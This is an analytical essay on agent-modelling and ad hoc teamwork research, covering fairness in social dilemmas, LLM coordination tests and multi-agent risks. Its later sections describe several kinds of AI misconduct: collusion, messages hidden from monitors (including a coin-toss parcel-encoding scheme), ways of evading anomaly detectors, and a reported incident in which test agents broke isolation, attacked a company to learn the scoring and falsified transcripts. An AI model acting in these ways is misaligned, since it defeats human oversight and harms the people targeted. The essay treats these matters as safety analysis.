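Cooperative AI researchers cite this work mostly as background. Dafoe and colleagues cite Albrecht and Stone's survey of agent modelling as a review of research on learning preferences from behaviour. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) cites the group's textbook and a 2026 paper on fairness that Albrecht co-wrote. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) cites Stone's 2010 challenge and ROTATE, neither of which came from Edinburgh.

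A citation is weak evidence of influence, because a paper can cite a method without using it. It is unclear whether the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, or any similar programme has used the group's algorithms or software.

### Shared goals and mixed motives

Ad hoc teamwork assumes a common objective, which most situations lack. Albrecht and colleagues tested HBA's priors on 78 games, of which only 21 are no-conflict games, the kind Pareto Actor-Critic was designed for. Nearly all the rest have *mixed motives*, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

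The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why better prediction may not help. These are the agenda's rewards:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −0.5, B gets 1.5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 1.5, B gets −0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Even a perfect model of B would not change A's best choice, because A does better by defecting whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −0.5 by cooperating. In the foraging round, by contrast, A's prediction determined which item it should go for.

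The problem would be solved if B could commit to cooperating only if A does, because A would then get 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Repeated play can have a similar effect, as when HBA cooperated with some visitors at the 2012 exhibition. But repetition only helps if the partner responds to defection, and HBA had no way to make a commitment itself.

Deeper reasoning can even destroy cooperation. If both players know that a game lasts ten rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth. Cooperating in the ninth then can't lead the other player to cooperate in the tenth, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and so on back to the first round. Dafoe and colleagues point out that this argument only works if each player knows that the other knows the length, and so on through enough levels.

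### When equal rewards discourage cooperation

A *sequential social dilemma* spreads this kind of conflict over many steps, so cooperating means following a certain policy instead of choosing a single action. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) studied such dilemmas among unequal agents. Three of the five authors listed Edinburgh as an affiliation, one of them jointly with a university in Izmir. The other two were Hüseyin Aydın, at universities in Ankara and Utrecht, and Albrecht, at DeepFlow.

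They used two existing games. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent each earn 1 for any coin they collect, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. In Harvest, ten agents earn 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow back only if the agents leave others nearby, so greedy picking makes the apples run out. An agent can also zap another agent, removing the target from the game for 25 steps.

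A common remedy is to change the agents' rewards so that they avoid inequality. One version, *inequity aversion*, replaces agent i's reward r_i with:

```
r̂_i = r_i − α/(N−1) Σ_j≠i max(e_j − e_i, 0)
          − β/(N−1) Σ_j≠i max(e_i − e_j, 0)

e_i = γ λ (previous e_i) + r_i
```

N is the number of agents, and e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards fade at a rate set by γ and λ. The α term penalises the agent for having less than others, and the β term for having more. Another version, *social value orientation*, penalises an agent when the ratio between the others' average e and its own differs from a target. With the target used here, the penalty is zero when the agent's e equals the others' average.

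Both methods treat an agent with more reward as having behaved more selfishly. That is reasonable when agents are alike, but not when one earns more for the same work. Suppose two agents each pick one apple, worth 0.5 to A and 1.5 to B. With α = 1 and β = 0.05, and ignoring earlier rewards, A's adjusted reward is 0.5 − 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = −0.5. If A had zapped B first, B would have picked nothing, and A's adjusted reward would be 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.475. The fairness term therefore gives A a reason to attack an agent that did nothing wrong, even though the attack reduces the pair's total reward from 2 to 0.5.

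Demir and colleagues propose three changes.

They *judge each agent by its own range*, rescaling e so that the agent's lowest value so far counts as 0 and its highest as 1. In the example, if A's values range from 0 to 0.5 and B's from 0 to 1.5, both agents score 1 when each picks an apple. A then keeps its full 0.5. If it zaps B, it gets only 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so it no longer gains by attacking.

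*Agents whose actions affect others more can be given a stronger incentive to be fair.* The paper does this by multiplying each agent's α and β by a number φ, which can be larger for agents with more influence. It compares this with progressive taxation.

The original methods need every agent's rewards at every step. The new version uses local information instead. Each agent receives the current scores of the agents it can see. For the others, it uses the most recent estimate held by any agent in view, so estimates pass from agent to agent.

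They tested these changes in two unequal versions of each game, with ten training runs per method. All the agents used independent Q-learning.

| Game | Inequality | Original fairness methods | Revised methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One agent earns 0.5 per coin, the other 1.5 | Partial cooperation with inequity aversion, little with social value orientation | More cooperation; with inequity aversion, both agents took only their own coins |
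| Coins | After one agent takes the other's coin, only its own colour appears for 25 steps | More cooperation than with no fairness term | Cooperation developed faster |
| Harvest | Five agents earn 0.5 per apple, five earn 1.5 | Low earners stopped moving, or singled out high earners to zap | Both groups took part, and the targeted zapping stopped |
| Harvest | Five agents have a wider zapping beam | Inequity aversion widened the gap between the groups | The groups had similar returns, with less zapping |

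The low earners in Harvest stopped moving under inequity aversion, apparently because the penalties for falling behind were so heavy. Under social value orientation, they attacked the high earners, as in the example above. These failures are good evidence that equal reward is the wrong target for unequal agents.

The evidence for the remedy is less clear, because the experiments applied all three changes together. The values of φ also complicate the comparison with the original method. In Coins, they ranged from 4 to 13.5 for inequity aversion, which made α and β much larger than in the original. Rescaling limits each gap between agents to 1, so larger weights may have been necessary, but some of the improvement could come from the weights alone. The values also did not always follow the stated principle. The agent whose thefts changed which coins appeared had a φ of 8, while its ordinary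 partner had 13.5. The paper suggests that agents could learn these values in future.

The method also requires someone to set every agent's reward and every agent to report its scores honestly. A single designer can arrange both, but two competing companies would need a contract or a regulator, which brings back the problems of commitment and institutions.

### Do the ideas carry over to language-model agents?

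Agents built on language models start with a lot of general knowledge, so they may not need a list of teammate types or millions of training steps to work with an unfamiliar partner. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this knowledge helps, but not reliably.

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), Hayler, Chirra and colleagues tested models in nine small games. The team was at Oxford, and the Cooperative AI Foundation partly funded one member. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must say which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off as a free signal, or spend 5 to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal. Either player can also give up for a small reward.

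The signal is useless unless Bob knows what it means. Suppose Alice expects Bob to guess after seeing the signal, and thinks he will read it as she intends with probability *p*. Signalling is then worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), while removing the wall is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she should signal only if *p* is above 0.75. A stranger is equally likely to use either code, so *p* is 0.5 and she should remove the wall.

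Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro used "on" to mean cat, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. Each called its own reading the usual or natural one. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. With the copy, it turned the light on whether it saw a cat or a dog, so Bob could not use the light to identify the animal.

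Larger models were not consistently better. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the safe policy, but the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

The researchers also asked five models to write programs that played both roles. These programs scored worse when paired with separately written ones, even those by the same model. Many relied on alphabetical order, a fragile rule because the order can change between languages. In German, for example, the word for "dog" (*Hund*) comes before the word for "cat" (*Katze*).

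As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. When each model played with a copy of itself, the instruction reduced failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. But it made agents too cautious in games where they had time to develop a convention together. Developers would also have to agree on the instruction in advance, which is a mild form of the prior coordination that ad hoc teamwork rules out.

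The results are better when a task offers a cue that points most agents to the same choice. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models and found that they often matched or outperformed people at coordinating without communication, but consistently failed when the cue depended on common sense about numbers or on subtle cultural knowledge. The two studies are compatible, since a model can be good at finding an obvious choice and still fail to notice when there isn't one.

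Collaboration remains difficult even when agents can talk. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) present their work as a test of ad hoc collaboration and cite Stone's 2010 challenge. They tested 32 models on 6-by-6 mazes, alone and in pairs. Each agent in a pair saw about half the squares, and the two had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. Two copies of Grok 3, for example, got confused because one gave coordinates as row and column and the other read them as column and row.

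When two different models were paired, their score depended on which spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, where 1 means reaching the goal. o3 tended to set out a clear coordinate system when it went first, but partly imitated its partner's vaguer style when it went second. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) found a similar loss in eleven models. It attributes 80% to 86% of the loss to coordination, and the rest to the difficulty of combining two partial descriptions.

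Teams made up of different agents don't always do badly. In the card game Hanabi, teams of Grok 3 Mini copies averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini copies averaged 11.3. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that teams combining the two models scored between those averages, whereas traditional reinforcement learning agents often do much worse with unfamiliar partners. The paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

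Partners that adapt are harder to cooperate with. In *NestRL* (2026), a language-model agent succeeded every time with partners that didn't adapt. With adaptive partners, it succeeded 89% of the time when all the partners had the same abilities, but only 33% when their abilities differed. An agent trained with adaptive partners succeeded 82% and 77% of the time, respectively. General knowledge was therefore enough when the partners had the same abilities, but practice with suitable partners helped far more when their abilities differed. This supports the Edinburgh group's emphasis on practice partners, although the language-model agent played only 50 episodes in each condition.

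Type inference also applies fairly directly to cooperative AI. *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses a language model to classify an unfamiliar partner from a short record of its play in the cooking game Overcooked. Showing the model similar past examples consistently improved how well the agent adapted. As with HBA, the partner types come from a prepared list.

### A proposal for groups of language models

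These tests measure whether agents complete a task together, but a group can cooperate smoothly and still do something harmful. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) proposes a research agenda for this problem. It is a position paper with no experiments, written at the University of Hamburg, DeepFlow and Nanyang Technological University rather than at Edinburgh.

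The researchers start from three kinds of failure that Hammond and colleagues identified: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They focus on two examples. In *toxic agreement*, agents repeat and reinforce one another's harmful statements. In *groupthink*, agents give up correct judgements to conform with the rest. Testing each model alone could miss both problems.

The agenda has three parts:

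- **Evaluation.** Researchers would measure the behaviour of individual agents, the messages between them and the state of the whole group.
- **Explanation.** They would use *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of a network's internal workings, to find which components cause a failure. A "mechanism card" would record the evidence and suggest where to intervene.
- **Intervention.** They would adjust only those components, first temporarily and then through limited retraining, and test for side effects.

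In an invented example, two agents talk each other into excluding a group of people from a forum. Researchers trace the decision to an *attention head*, a small component that in this case copies harmful words from the other agent's message. When they weaken its effect, the agents no longer decide to exclude the group.

Lee and colleagues argue that this would be more robust than instructions in a prompt, which can fail when the wording or context changes. They cite studies in which researchers changed single models' behaviour this way, but the method is untested on groups. They acknowledge that analysing large groups would take a lot of computing power, and that findings from one system may not apply to another. A company can also examine its own agent's network but usually not a stranger's, so the proposal suits groups run by one organisation better than it suits ad hoc teamwork, where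 agents meet as strangers.

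## Could better modelling of other agents make AI systems less safe?

An agent that can predict strangers and fit in with their plans is useful to its owner, but it may harm other people. The danger depends on what the agents want and on whether people want them to cooperate. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use these two questions to define three kinds of failure:

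| Failure | What the agents want | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same thing | They fail to cooperate | Two cars block an ambulance because each pulls over to a different side |
| Conflict | Different things, with some shared interests | They reach an outcome that is Pareto-dominated | Several users of a lake fish it until nothing is left |
| Collusion | To gain at somebody else's expense | They cooperate where people want them to compete or to check one another | Petrol stations keep their prices high |

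Hammond and colleagues recommend agent modelling as a remedy for miscoordination and refer readers to Albrecht and Stone's survey. But better prediction would also affect conflict and collusion, where it could do harm as well as good.

### When agents have the same goal

The ambulance example comes from an experiment with GPT-3.5, an old language model. The researchers trained one copy on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations without this training and in 31 of 40 with it.

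A car that modelled the other driver could avoid some of these failures. If it saw the other car drift left, it could infer which rule that car followed and move left too. But if both cars do this at once, the American car moves left and the Indian car moves right, so they swap sides and still block the ambulance. Prediction helps if only one car adapts, or if one can announce what it will do and the other follows.

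Designers may also be tempted to leave less room for error when predictions are good. Suppose a car crosses a junction whenever it is 99% sure that the other driver will give way. Even if its estimates are exactly right, the other driver will fail to give way in one of every 100 such crossings, on average.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others. Conflict and collusion come from the agents' incentives rather than a lack of ability, so the same improvements may make them worse.

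### When agents have different goals

In mixed-motive situations, agents often fail to reach a deal because neither knows what the other would accept. Better prediction can solve this problem, but it can also let one side take all the gains.

Suppose an agent is selling a software licence that costs nothing to supply. The licence is worth either 10 or 4 to the buyer, with equal probability. A price of 10 earns the seller 5 on average and a price of 4 earns 4, so the seller charges 10 and loses half its sales. If it could tell which kind of buyer it faced, it would charge each buyer what the licence is worth to them, and every sale would go through.

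Now suppose the licence is worth 10 to half the buyers and 6 to the rest. The seller asks for 6, because that earns more on average than asking for 10. Every buyer accepts, and those who value the licence at 10 gain 4. A seller that could tell the two groups apart would charge the first group 10. This wouldn't produce any extra sales, and would only move the gain from those buyers to the seller.

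Agents can also exploit others by misleading them. Hammond and colleagues cite two studies in which agents learned to do this without being programmed to deceive. In one, a trading agent manipulated a financial benchmark because this raised its profit. In the other, an agent manipulated others through a shared communication channel.

How agents use their abilities may matter more than how well they predict other agents. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of language models play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. According to Hammond and colleagues, the models had similar capabilities at the start. These models are now old, but the result suggests that making an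 agent better at predicting its partner won't by itself make it cooperative.

### When people don't want agents to cooperate

At the 2012 exhibition, HBA sometimes cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it could predict that a visitor would respond badly to a defection. Suppose instead that the players are two petrol stations, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Each earns 3 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If only one station cuts its price, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. A pricing agent that expects its rival to match any price cut would keep its own price high, and drivers would pay more. The agents wouldn't need to exchange messages, so an investigator might find no evidence of an agreement.

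Pricing algorithms may already have learned to collude. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence of learned collusion, although it is indirect, since it comes from margins and not from the algorithms' reasoning.

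Agents that exchange messages may be able to hide them from an overseer. Motwani and colleagues asked language models to conceal a message in innocent-looking text while an equally capable model monitored it. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while GPT-2 showed no ability to do it. Success rates rose when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

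Several proposals for controlling advanced AI use one AI system to check another, which fails if the two collude. A system that could infer an unfamiliar partner's goals and go along with them would be well suited to such collusion. Ad hoc teamwork research tries to develop that ability, though so far mostly in small games where cooperation is desirable.

Agent modelling could also help people detect collusion. A regulator could model how sellers would set prices independently, then investigate any whose prices move together more than the model predicts. Foxabbott and colleagues propose preventing collusion by changing the actions, observations or rewards in a partially observable stochastic game, the model the Edinburgh group also uses. They have tried only a few such changes, in toy games. Researchers are also developing audits for collusion within teams that are supposed to cooperate,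 as in *Colosseum* (2026).

### When a teammate means harm

Ad hoc teamwork assumes that teammates share the learner's objective. This assumption is reasonable for robots from a known supplier, but less so on an open network where anyone can add an agent. A hostile partner can use the learner's model against it.

In the foraging round, A decides to go for the large item after B takes just two steps towards the middle. A hostile B could take those steps, then turn back once A had set off. A would earn nothing, instead of the 1 it would have earned by ignoring B.

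An attacker with a copy of a robot's finished policy could search automatically for behaviour that makes the robot fail, much as ROTATE searches for useful practice partners.

Hammond and colleagues warn that an agent may do well with partners that share its objectives but not with malicious ones, and recommend testing agents with many kinds of partner. The Edinburgh experiments covered some of these. HBA was tested with faulty teammates that changed type at random, and some of the simulated patients in Assistax had tremors or weak joints. Other agents faced open opponents, such as the attackers in GPL's FortAttack tests and the predators that chased the prey LIAM controlled. But the main tests of HBA, LIAM, GPL and BRDiv did not include a teammate that pretended to help in order to do harm. LIAM's developers left deceptive agents to future work.

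Training with hostile partners is not a simple solution because it can make learners worse at cooperating. In the ROTATE experiments, which were not Edinburgh work, learners trained this way did badly in kitchen tasks that the chefs could not complete alone. The test partners were not hostile, so the experiments did not measure how much protection the training gave.

NashPG, a 2026 method on the Autonomous Agents Research Group's publication list, is designed to achieve low *exploitability*, meaning that even an opponent that plays a best response can gain little. It matched or beat earlier methods on this measure in classic benchmark games, and it also works in large games such as no-limit poker. In these games, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the agent never has to decide whether to trust a partner.

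### Could an unexpected action serve as a warning?

A safety team could compare each agent's behaviour with a model of how it normally behaves and alert a person when the two no longer match. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's statistical test could detect the mismatch. It can reject a model without comparing it with others, so the team wouldn't have to list every kind of misbehaviour in advance. This would probably work best for malfunctioning agents, because they aren't trying to avoid detection.

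A hostile agent could behave normally until it had a good opportunity to do harm. The test requires a series of actions, but one action may be enough to cause the damage.

Agents could also hide messages in choices that look random. Suppose an agent sorts parcels and normally sends each one to the left or right belt with equal probability. It could encode a message in these choices, using left for 0 and right for 1. If it encrypted the message well, the choices would look like coin tosses, and a test of the choices alone couldn't detect the message. Twenty parcels would be enough to pick one of about a million plans. The receiver would need to know the code, so the risk is greater between agents that have had a chance to agree on one than between strangers.

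The model of normal behaviour may also be wrong. If petrol stations were already colluding when somebody collected the data, high prices would look normal. An honest agent in an unfamiliar situation could also set off the alarm.

Even a test that rarely raises false alarms can produce many of them if it is run often on many agents. If the test wrongly rejected two correct models in every 1,000, a single check of 1,200 well-behaved agents would produce two or three false alarms. Hourly checks would produce almost 60 a day, and people might stop investigating alarms properly.

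A detector can still be useful if agents learn to evade it. Wang and Wellman studied *spoofing*, a way of misleading other traders about the market. According to Hammond and colleagues, Wang and Wellman's spoofing agent could adapt to evade better and better detectors, but its spoofing became less effective. Similarly, an agent that has to look normal may be able to do less harm.

### The July 2026 incident

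An incident in July 2026 showed that agents can cooperate against their developer's wishes. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 700 then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test was scored. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had limited time at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools it describes as often unreliable.

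These agents were based on OpenAI's language models and did not come from the Edinburgh research. They could share their plans in writing, so they didn't have to infer them from one another's behaviour. The incident is therefore weak evidence about whether better agent modelling would make collusion more likely. It is stronger evidence that monitoring needs reliable records, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Understanding another agent's intentions can also help an agent refuse to join in. One agent concluded that another was acting maliciously and decided not to take part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a post about the report on the forum LessWrong.

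### Explaining what agents did

After an alarm, someone has to work out why the agent acted as it did. AXIS, the Edinburgh system that explains agents' behaviour by running simulations, could help. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025; also at AAMAS 2026) describes how it works.

Suppose a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. AXIS gives a language model a description of the scene and lets it query a driving simulator. The model can add or remove a vehicle, change what a vehicle does, or check what a vehicle was doing at a certain time. In one scenario, the car stayed in its lane when the simulator removed a second car or stopped it from merging in front. AXIS's explanation was that the first car had changed lanes to avoid the second.

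These what-if questions address a weakness of the statistical test, which can only evaluate how a partner responded to what actually happened. However, AXIS needs a simulator that can run the agents' policies, and running a stranger's agent this way is rarely possible.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS in ten driving scenarios. Claude 3.5, a language model that wrote none of the explanations, rated from 1 to 5 how closely each one matched an expert's. It also used each explanation to choose a vehicle's goal and next action from four options. In each table cell, the first number is for the explanation-writing model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS.

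| Model | Correctness | Goals identified | Next actions identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, Claude identified 56% of goals and 53% of next actions. Explanations from the models alone therefore helped little with goals and usually made Claude less accurate.

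Correctness improved for all five models, but the comparison favoured AXIS. AXIS could produce an explanation in each of up to ten rounds, and the researchers reported the one with the best combined ratings from Claude for correctness and preference. They made no such selection for the models without AXIS. The predictions of goals and actions are better evidence because they played no part in the selection. Goal predictions improved for four models, though most gains were not much larger than the margin of error. Predictions of the next action improved for two models and got worse for three.

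No people have judged the explanations yet, though Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study with human participants. They acknowledge that the language model ratings they used instead can be biased. They tested AXIS only on driving, with at most five vehicles, so it is unclear whether it would work with hundreds of agents. For now, AXIS is better suited to suggesting causes for an investigator to check than to deciding whether an agent is safe.

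### Does this work count as AI safety?

Researchers disagree about whether work like this belongs to AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review co-written by one of AXIS's developers, argues for a broad definition. It examined 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and others covered MARL research on safety and cooperation. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that AI safety continues the work of older fields such as aviation safety. In their view, treating it mainly as the prevention of *existential risk*, such as human extinction, could exclude people who work on other dangers. Kasirzadeh makes the same case to policymakers in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press.

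Others use a narrower definition because they think the largest danger is also close. The essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* objects to calling existential risk a "long-term" problem, because AI with some chance of ending humanity may arrive within a few years. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Safety Policy Won’t Go On Like This* says other concerns are "pretty secondary" to preventing AI from killing people. Both suggest the objection that a field covering every kind of failure could neglect the worst one, though neither is a direct reply to the review.

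The review can't settle this disagreement, because the breadth it found partly reflects where and how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked. They searched for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary research on reliability. They left out online forums and most papers without peer review, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place, and their search ended in November 2023. They acknowledge these omissions.

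*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the narrower view the "Catastrophic Conception" and argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. Collusion illustrates why the boundary is hard to draw. Agents that learn to keep petrol prices high cause ordinary economic harm, but a similar ability could help advanced systems get round the checks meant to control them.

Even the broad definition wouldn't include all the Edinburgh work, because the review excluded papers whose motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI. AXIS would probably qualify, since its developers present it as a response to risks such as collusion and miscoordination, but a paper solely about making agents collect food faster would not. Under the narrower definition, AXIS would also have to help prevent a catastrophe, and tests with five simulated cars provide little evidence of that.
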